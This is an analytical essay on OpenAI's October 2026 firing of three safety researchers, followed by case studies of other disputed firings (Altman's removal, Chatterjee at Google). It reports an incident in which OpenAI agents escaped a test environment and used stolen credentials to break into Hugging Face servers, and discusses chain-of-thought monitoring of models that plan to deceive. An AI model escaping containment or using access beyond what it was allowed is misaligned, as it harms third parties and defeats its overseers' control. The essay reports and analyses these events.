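The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers became public on 1 October 2026. The researchers published their account a week later, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner waited about two months to publicly describe his own firing. OpenAI replied the day after they published, so outsiders can compare what the two sides said about the same points at almost the same time. But at the end of October, members of Congress were still asking OpenAI what information the three had shared.

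### The researchers and the Hugging Face investigation

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring advanced AI models. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and someone who reads it may notice that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. New designs could make this monitoring impossible by letting models do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang started a position paper with people from several AI companies about how fragile such monitoring was.

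Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published on 8 October. Korbak came from Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had dropped in its Astra models. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and ran similar tests at OpenAI. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

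In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

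### What each side said between 1 and 9 October

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had parted ways with them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI also said an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", breaking the trust its work depended on. It did not identify the information or the organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) gave the same explanation.

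The first version of the Journal's article did not name the researchers, but an updated version did, citing anonymous people with knowledge of the matter. The three later wrote that they had not told the media about their firings and would have preferred to stay out of the news. If so, someone else disclosed a confidential personnel matter to the Journal, and readers saw the three accused of leaking by name a week before hearing from them.

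The researchers addressed their four-page letter to three groups that oversee or advise on OpenAI's work, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time. They argued that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

Korbak and colleagues also answered two rumours. The first was that they were the source for an article The Information published on 1 September about a supposedly less monitorable design behind the Astra model. They denied this and said the article had undermined their attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs. The second rumour concerned a "shared board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised it with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption.

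OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that it had acted after a "thorough investigation", as CBS News reported, and that the three had violated "clear policies". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also stated, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," and praised the researchers' contributions and their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

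Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also responded with an internal memo. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations. It did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

### What reason did OpenAI give each researcher?

OpenAI's public statements accuse all three of mishandling sensitive information and do not distinguish between them. The researchers' own accounts do.

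| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and she opened a sensitive email by accident |
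| Balesni | The letter does not state one | His work required talking to people outside OpenAI, and he removed sensitive details before he shared anything |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was given the reason only orally, so there may be no document he could publish as proof. His description also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI objected to what he told METR, how he sent it, or his not asking permission first.

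An investigator's technical contact has to pass on information, but usually doesn't decide alone how much the investigator may see. If Korbak gave METR data that OpenAI had decided to withhold, the company could reasonably object, even if METR needed the data. If he only answered METR's questions more frankly than his managers liked, OpenAI fired him for helping an investigation it had requested. METR would have received his messages, so it could help establish which happened.

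Wang's account is the most specific and probably the easiest to check. She said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access. IT should still have her requests, the email system may have recorded which messages she opened, and the executive knows whether she reported it.

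If Wang only opened one email by accident, firing her seems very harsh, since OpenAI had created the problem and failed to fix it. If the records show that she read the executive's email for weeks, her account is seriously misleading. OpenAI's reference to a pattern suggests that it had more against the three than one accidental click. But it did not say whether each of them had broken the rules several times or whether it was counting one violation by each as a pattern.

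Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety first, but this was his view of its motive, not the reason it gave him. The letter defends him against a suggestion that he shared material improperly. He was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this effort with board members and senior executives and checked in with his managers throughout.

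Balesni's work would have been difficult to do without touching on secrets. Companies can hardly agree to avoid certain designs without discussing the designs they are considering, which are among their most valuable secrets. An executive could support an agreement and still be angry that a particular slide was shared. The letter says Balesni understood that senior people supported the work, which is weaker than saying they approved everything he shared. He also seems to have decided for himself which details were too sensitive. A message from a manager approving the material would largely clear him.

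### Did OpenAI's explanation change?

OpenAI's accusations against the three researchers became more serious between 1 and 9 October, but hardly more specific. The company first said they had mishandled information, then alleged a pattern of misconduct and a breach larger than they had admitted. It never said what the information was, who had received it or which rule the three had broken. It also denied retaliation for the first time, but the researchers had only just made that accusation publicly.

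These statements do not contradict one another. The word "accessing" in the first fits Wang's case well, so OpenAI may already have had the executive's email in mind. More importantly, OpenAI's public explanation did not mention METR, but the reason Korbak says he heard in private did. If he is right, the company left out the part that would have looked worst, since many people would object to a lab firing the person who helped outsiders investigate it. OpenAI might answer that METR was only part of a larger problem with Korbak's conduct.

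The two sides disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI wrote that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Each may be describing a different rule. OpenAI could have had a clear general ban on sharing secrets without permission but no settled rule on what METR's contact could tell METR. OpenAI could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the relevant rules and the dates they took effect. A rule that took effect only after the conduct could not justify the firings.

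Judging by the researchers' own accounts, the accusations against them had little in common, since one concerned an accidental click on an executive's email and another concerned how Korbak wrote to METR. This lack of connection counts against OpenAI, but reports later in October suggested that its suspicions were more closely related.

### The Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt

OpenAI reportedly fired the three after it checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to Constantin. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app whose disappearing messages setting deletes each message from both people's phones after a set time.

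Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny wrongdoing and say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with Korbak's work, since METR could hardly have investigated the incident without non-public information. The researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without authorization.

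Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (23 October 2026) notes that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That gives them a plausible reason to talk to Greenblatt, but it could also have led them to tell him too much, since people who believe a design is dangerous may be more willing to break a rule to warn someone about it.

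If these reports are right, the researchers' best public argument does not address OpenAI's most serious suspicion, because Korbak's job of talking to METR would not entitle him to discuss model designs with someone at Redwood Research. The letter of 8 October does not mention Greenblatt or Signal. OpenAI wrote the next day that the breach went beyond what the three had disclosed, and it may have meant these chats. The researchers could have left them out because they considered them ordinary conversations, because a lawyer advised it, or because they were awkward to explain. The omission is a reason for some caution about the rest of the letter, but it does not prove a leak.

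The reports also don't make clear which outside organisation the Journal meant on 1 October. Korbak's account points to METR, and the Signal reports point to Redwood Research. OpenAI may have had complaints about both, or the Journal may have meant another group.

### What do disappearing messages prove?

The setting shows that someone wanted the messages deleted, but not what they contained. An employee passing secrets to an outsider would probably use it, but so might one who was gossiping, complaining about a manager or arranging dinner. People at AI labs also have reason to delete messages because foreign spies may try to get into their phones. A researcher who discusses sensitive subjects and keeps no copies could be more careful than their colleagues.

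Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% chance that a researcher leaked secrets, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. These numbers are invented. If 60% of researchers who don't leak also use the setting with friends at other organisations, it is only 1.5 times as common among leakers, and learning that the researcher used it raises the chance to 27%. If just 10% of them use it, it is nine times as common among leakers, and the chance rises to 69%. Outsiders therefore need to know how common the setting is among OpenAI's staff, especially those who regularly talk to outside researchers.

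Another possible innocent explanation is that Greenblatt had made disappearing messages his default on Signal. Either person in a one-to-one chat can turn the setting on for both, and users can make it the default for every new chat they start. It could therefore have appeared in his chats with all three researchers without any of them choosing it. In that case it would reflect his habits more than theirs, and finding it on three phones would add little to finding it on one.

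OpenAI may have a rule against using disappearing messages for work. Such a rule would be reasonable, because companies have to keep records that may matter in lawsuits and government inquiries. In a letter published by Casar's office (2026), members of Congress were asking OpenAI from 10 August for the logs of the Hugging Face incident, which they said OpenAI had "failed to detect for several days". Under such a rule, OpenAI could establish a violation without recovering any messages if it could show that the chats were about work. But enforcing the rule against the researchers would be selective if managers and executives also used disappearing messages for work.

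The deleted messages make it hard for either side to prove its case. OpenAI can't quote a message that no longer exists, and the researchers can't show that their conversations were harmless. Greenblatt may remember what they discussed, but if he did receive secrets, he would have a reason to deny it. The company may therefore have meant "trust" literally, in that it couldn't find out what the three had told him and was unwilling to leave people it doubted with access to its most valuable designs. An at-will employer can fire someone for that, but it is a weaker claim than OpenAI's public claim that an investigation had found violations.

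### Why did OpenAI look at their phones?

Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI therefore probably suspected something before it saw the Signal chats, unless the researchers offered their phones without being asked. If the researchers handed over their phones willingly, they may have thought they had nothing to hide, or they may have expected to lose their jobs if they refused.

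The Information's article of 1 September may have prompted the inquiry. It concerned the design of a new model, two of the three researchers worked on monitoring such models, and colleagues were evidently discussing whether they had leaked it. A company has an ordinary reason to investigate the people who knew its technical secrets when those secrets appear in the press. The inquiry looks like a routine search for a leak if OpenAI questioned everyone with access to the design and inspected other people's phones too, but it looks much worse if OpenAI began with its best-known internal critics.

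According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The reports don't connect the three researchers to that case. But a company that believes someone has bugged its executives will be stricter with everyone, and may treat an opened executive email or a deleted chat as a serious threat. This would help explain why conduct the researchers considered normal in the summer led to their dismissal by October.

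Wang's access to the executive's email could also have started the inquiry. She says she reported the mistake herself. If OpenAI first learned of it from her report and then used it as a reason to fire her, other employees may well keep quiet about their own mistakes.

### The arguments for OpenAI and for the researchers

OpenAI can argue that outside evaluation depends on strict rules. A lab that gives METR access to its systems has to decide what METR may see and publish, and how METR will protect what it sees. If individual employees widen that access whenever they think it would help, the lab can't rely on any agreement it makes and may become less willing to let evaluators in. Safety researchers also know some of the company's most sensitive information, including weaknesses that a hostile government could exploit. If someone intercepted their messages, the harm would be the same whatever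 the researchers' intentions.

The timing also gives OpenAI's account some support. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the firings became public, Altman had promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Firing METR's contact so soon afterwards was bound to make that promise look insincere. If OpenAI had only wanted to get rid of three critics, it could have waited for a quieter month, so it may have thought the matter was urgent. But this is weak evidence, because angry managers sometimes act at bad times.

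The researchers can argue that an evaluator who receives only approved answers may miss what the lab would prefer to hide. They wrote that close communication with outside investigators was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators often don't know which questions to ask until someone inside explains how the system works. If employees risk being fired under an unwritten rule for explaining it, they will probably say as little as possible. This would make outside evaluations less useful even if OpenAI's accusations were entirely true.

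They can also point to how OpenAI handled the firings. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company fired him in one meeting without giving him the reason in writing. A lab that wanted to establish what had happened could have shown each researcher the evidence and published a short statement with their replies. Wang went further than the letter, writing that OpenAI had previously pushed out others "under suspicious circumstances" and urging employees to take a stand.

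Support for slowing AI development cannot by itself explain the firings. The three wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the *Pacing the Frontier* petition made popular, and that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. If the company had wanted to punish everyone who held such views, it would have had to punish hundreds of people. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than pressing board members to limit a design the company may want to use.

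In its reply, OpenAI accepted part of what the researchers wanted. It agreed that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors, BNN Bloomberg reported. Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, had already described monitorability as fragile and getting worse, in remarks quoted in the letter. So OpenAI did not publicly reject the researchers' main warning. The harder question was whether the company would give up a profitable design to keep its models monitorable. The three said it should not go ahead with changes that made monitoring worse.

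The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow what outside auditors could see. If OpenAI gives METR or a similar group the access that Altman promised, the firings are less likely to have been part of a retreat from outside scrutiny. A contract that limits auditors to a narrow scope, or lets OpenAI decide which employees may speak to them, would support the researchers' fear.

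### What did members of Congress ask?

On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

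The question about other employees may be the most useful. An honest answer would show whether the three were an exception, unless OpenAI had recorded every such firing under another reason and could truthfully answer "no". The lawmakers would learn more from figures on how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rules. OpenAI could decline to answer or answer only in general terms, because a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee's subpoena, has no legal force.

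OpenAI had earlier answered Casar's letter of 10 August about the Hugging Face incident with some information but not the logs he had requested, and he called the response "insufficient", according to Casar's office (2026). In a follow-up letter, he noted that METR had listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR's investigation had therefore given OpenAI's critics new questions to ask. That could have annoyed managers who dealt with Korbak, but OpenAI had invited METR in and must have expected some uncomfortable findings.

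The October letter also contains evidence of how OpenAI handled warnings. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that, months before the break-in, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention these warnings. If the two employees kept their jobs, the episode suggests that OpenAI ignored unwelcome advice but did not punish the people who gave it.

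Later work by OpenAI suggests the two had a point. On 29 October the company said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, so better monitoring might have prevented it. But people who design a monitor after an incident know what it needs to catch, so a successful replay doesn't prove the same monitor would have worked in July. The result also doesn't show whether Korbak, Wang or Balesni mishandled information.

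California's whistleblower laws may not protect the conduct the lawmakers were defending. SB 53 does not cover messages to METR or Greenblatt. Warnings that the three gave their superiors or the board might qualify for protection, in which case OpenAI would face the same demanding standard of proof as PPG did in *Lawson*.

### What is agreed, asserted and unknown?

The table divides the main points as they stood at the end of October 2026.

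| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ended the employment of all three | Agreed |
| The three spoke up and challenged ideas inside the company | Agreed |
| Keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry | Agreed |
| The three violated clear policies, in a pattern of misconduct | Asserted by OpenAI |
| The firings were not about safety concerns | Asserted by OpenAI |
| The three worked within OpenAI's norms as they then stood | Asserted by the researchers |
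| OpenAI told Korbak that it was firing him over his communication with METR | Asserted by Korbak |
| Wang opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes | Asserted by the researchers |
| Balesni removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | Asserted by the researchers |
| Whether Greenblatt received any secrets | Unknown; OpenAI reportedly suspected it and the researchers deny it |
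| Who turned on the disappearing messages | Unknown |
| What led OpenAI to inspect the phones | Unknown |
| How OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things | Unknown |

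## What kind of later evidence settles a disputed firing?

Someone already knows the answers to most of the open questions about OpenAI's October firings. OpenAI knows why it inspected the researchers' phones, and METR should have the messages Korbak sent it. Whether outsiders learn the answers depends on who controls the evidence and whether anyone can force its release.

### Where the evidence comes from

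The best evidence of a motive is usually a document from before the dispute, when nobody was writing for a judge or a newspaper. If a manager at Ana's lab wrote in April that the lab should find a reason to get rid of her, and she did not send the file until May, that message would nearly settle why she lost her job. But the lab holds almost all such documents, and most never leave it. It may also routinely delete old messages unless it expects a lawsuit. Ana may have a few documents, such as a performance review, but publishing them could breach her confidentiality agreement.

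A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents through discovery, and a judge settles disputes about which ones are relevant. However, companies usually ask for a protective order that forbids the lawyers to share confidential material. The public then sees only what the parties file openly or show at trial, which may be nothing if the case settles early.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a comment to a reporter, because lying under oath is a crime and the opposing lawyer can ask about things a press statement would leave out, such as who first suggested the firing. Witnesses can testify at a trial or in a deposition, a recorded interview that normally takes place before the trial. A manager may still misremember a motive or describe it in the most flattering way, and a witness's own lawyer can tell them not to answer.

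A company can hire a law firm to investigate a firing. The firm may be able to read every message and interview everyone involved, so it can learn more about the motive than any outsider. But the company chooses the firm, sets its questions and normally decides what to publish. Outsiders typically get a summary or, as with Google's review of Gebru's exit, no findings.

Government agencies can demand records too, but only to investigate whether someone broke a law the agency enforces. Their cases often end on legal grounds or in a settlement, as many retaliation complaints to OSHA do. In July 2021 the National Labor Relations Board approved a private settlement between Google and Laurence Berland, one of several activist employees the company had fired. Fortune (2021) learned of it from records the board released under the Freedom of Information Act. The terms stayed secret, Google denied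 wrongdoing, and both sides declined to comment. Legislators can ask questions in public, as Casar did, but they need a subpoena to compel answers.

Colleagues can choose what to disclose, within the limits of their contracts. They can rarely say what managers discussed in private, but they may know how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. Google employees provided such evidence when they published internal review figures after Gebru's exit. Few speak under their own names, because they still work for the company or hold its shares.

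Outsiders can see what both sides do next without anyone having to release anything. If Ana's lab later kept another employee who had emailed out a similar file, its reason for firing her would look weaker. But the lab might have become more lenient because of the bad publicity over Ana, so later conduct is usually weak evidence of an earlier motive.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 has probably produced more public evidence than any other firing at an AI lab. Unusually, the board that fired him said little, and most of the staff took his side. The board announced on 17 November that he had hindered its work by being "not consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in Value the Markets, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

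The directors were reluctant to explain further, even to OpenAI's executives. At one meeting, the executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Altman returned within days. By then, outsiders knew that the board had fired him, officially for dishonesty, but not what he had allegedly lied about or whether that was the real reason.

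In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the November announcement had accurately given the board's reasons, but that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the power to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

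This is fairly strong evidence that the board's stated reason was not a pretext. WilmerHale had access to the records, and OpenAI's new leadership had little to gain by confirming that its predecessors had been sincere. But the directors could have sincerely distrusted Altman and been wrong about him. OpenAI did not publish the report (OODA Loop, 2024), and the summary did not explain why the board had lost trust (9to5Mac, 2024). Readers could not tell whether WilmerHale had found Altman honest, found him dishonest but not badly enough to require his removal, or not tried to decide. OpenAI announced his return to the board on the same day.

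Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her accusing Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes "outright lying to the board". One of her examples, which she raised again at the 2026 trial, was that the board learned late of ChatGPT's launch. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

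Toner had an interest in justifying a decision that had failed and led to her exit. But she now made claims that OpenAI could check, and the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. She also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, which fits WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development.

Hagey's reporting added more examples in 2025. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. He also failed to tell the board about Microsoft's unapproved test in India, which Kokotajlo made public in 2024. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it.

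These examples show how easily readers could misunderstand WilmerHale's finding about safety. The directors could have objected to wrong information about which changes had passed a safety review even if they didn't think any product was dangerous. Anyone who concluded from OpenAI's summary that the firing had nothing to do with safety oversight probably went too far.

Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that the independent directors asked him to write his 52-page memo, and that he thought they should fire Altman. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, while he waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

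Sutskever wrote the memo before the firing, but he wrote it to support an outcome he already wanted. The screenshots in it are better evidence than his commentary, because the people in them were writing for other purposes. But most or all of them came from Mira Murati, who presumably chose which ones to give him. He had not spoken to Brad Lightcap, Jason Kwon or others whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur to" him. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's view of a safety review, but he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was, and that the board had rushed the process because its directors were inexperienced.

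Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had used a form of disappearing email to send the board the memo about a concern, because he was afraid it would leak. Yet OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages suspicious in October 2026.

His deposition also shows how much a sworn witness can leave out. He still held equity in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, but his lawyer told him not to say how much the equity was worth. He had also written a critical memo about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side, and they argued that nobody had asked for it.

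Murati's own recorded testimony came in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. She had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony mattered because she had been the source of much of Sutskever's memo, but this also means the two aren't independent witnesses to the events she told him about. Sutskever did have some direct experience, since he testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

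Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause". Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. Even if his answer is true, the directors could have received wrong or incomplete information. The main dispute is therefore about what he intended, which is hard to prove even with the original messages.

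At the trial, Sutskever also explained why he had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return only days after voting to fire him. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Without that explanation, his signature could have meant that he no longer believed his own accusations.

None of this led to a ruling on Altman's honesty. On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on Musk's complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's victory therefore does not clear Altman of misleading the directors, and even a ruling on Musk's complaint might not have settled that question.

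Outsiders can now be fairly confident that the board fired Altman because it distrusted him, and they know many of the incidents behind that distrust. They learned much of this only because Musk sued over something else and the court considered the firing relevant. A fired researcher can't expect a similar lawsuit to make the evidence public.

### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, in March 2022. His work included judging whether Google could turn an AI method for arranging the components of a computer chip into a commercial product. In April 2020, Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, had posted a paper that called the method's layouts "superhuman or comparable". Chatterjee's team ran its own experiments and found that simulated annealing, a much older technique, did as well or better.

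Chatterjee gives his side in his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). In autumn 2020 he warned managers that Google might be committing fraud if it oversold the method to a company with which it was negotiating a cloud computing contract worth about $120 million. Eli Collins, a Google vice-president, wrote in the email discussion that he saw "a skeptical researcher rationally worried about the negative consequences of overselling a key partner". Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning for his "unprofessional tone" and for "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct. The warning lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year.

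*Nature* published a version of the paper in June 2021. Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rebuttal, but on 23 March 2022 a Google committee refused to let them publish it. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai and the board of Google's parent company, and Google fired him. The company told the New York Times only that it had "terminated" him "with cause", according to PYMNTS.

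Chatterjee sued that May. The warning is valuable evidence because Google wrote it almost a year before the firing and it mentions his claims of fraud. He also says that Google admitted, in a declaration filed in the case, that it had disciplined and fired him for raising concerns about fraud. That is his description of the declaration, and Google regarded his fraud claims as baseless. Even a sworn document can contain mistakes. Chatterjee swore that his complaint was true, but it dates the firing to 23 May 2022, more than two weeks after he sued.

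Google asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that it was just a disagreement between scientists about chip design. In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung rejected the request in a tentative ruling, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He reasoned that an internal personnel matter could also involve a report of unlawful conduct. Google had earlier won dismissal of some other claims. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law, so Chung did not decide whether Google had retaliated. No verdict or settlement seems to have become public since.

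The two sides may largely agree on what led to the firing, but they disagree about whether Chatterjee's accusations were a protected report or an unfounded attack on colleagues. Section 1102.5 requires only that he had reasonable cause to believe Google was breaking the law. Neither a finding that there was no fraud nor proof that the paper was wrong would therefore necessarily decide his case.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, rebuilt Google's chip method and reported in 2023 that it did not beat existing techniques. Google's researchers objected that the team had skipped an important training stage and used too little computing power. The team repeated the work with that training and more computing power. In the new results, published in 2025, the rebuilt method needed 9% to 44% more wire than a commercial tool on three public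 test designs. It did slightly better than simulated annealing on one of the three.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a warning to the paper that critics had questioned its performance claims. It removed the warning a year later and published an addendum with more details of the method. Google says it uses the method to design its own chips, which shows that the method works but not that it is better than the alternatives. By 2026 Google had not published results on public test designs, which would allow a direct comparison.

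The evidence so far favours Chatterjee's doubts about the method's superiority, but it does not establish fraud, which would require someone to have knowingly misled others. Dean and the paper's two lead authors say that *Nature* found the fraud allegations without merit. Measuring wires can show which method produces shorter ones, but learning why Google fired Chatterjee requires different evidence, which could include emails from his lawsuit.

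Chatterjee's complaint also contains some evidence of how Google treated other people who doubted the paper. He alleges that a manager denied a promotion to Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who co-wrote the rebuttal, partly because he had spent so much time on it "despite guidance to focus his efforts elsewhere". Even if the manager used those words, Google could defend the decision as an ordinary judgement about priorities. But Yazdanbakhsh had written in June 2021 that he feared retaliation, months before he could have known he would be denied the promotion.

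### Why most disputed firings never get this far

In 2019 Google stopped requiring employees to arbitrate disputes, which is probably one reason Chatterjee could sue in open court. Arbitration often allows less discovery than a court does, and the decision usually stays unpublished, so both sides might learn why the company fired someone without the public finding out.

A lawsuit may also not be worth the money. Suppose a researcher who earns $1 million a year is fired and finds another job at the same pay two months later. The researcher has lost about $167,000 in salary, and the legal fees for a case that goes to trial could easily exceed that. Lost equity could make the claim worth much more, but a new employer may replace some of it. So the researchers other labs most want to hire often have the least to gain from suing, even though they may know a lot about the lab that fired them.

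Cases can also take years. *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* (Albergotti, 2023) describes a lawsuit that began in 2016, after Google's subsidiary Nest fired a worker who had complained on Facebook about its management, and took seven years to settle. A quicker case may not leave a fuller public record. *Google, Ex-Employee End Job Bias Suit Over PTSD Accommodations* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that a former Google employee claimed the company had fired them for taking medical leave, and that a judge dismissed the claim in December 2025 because the two sides had settled in principle.

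Settlements often include a promise of confidentiality. A company has a particularly strong reason to settle when its own messages would look bad at a trial, so the documents that would best explain a firing may be the least likely to become public. But companies also settle cases they expect to win.

Some researchers would rather start a new job than spend years arguing about the old one. There are few leading AI labs, and a researcher who sues one may reasonably worry that the others will see them as a troublemaker. Both sides can also demand evidence in discovery, so the lab's lawyers could demand the researcher's private messages about the company to colleagues and outside experts. A researcher with a good case may decide not to sue to protect the people who wrote back.
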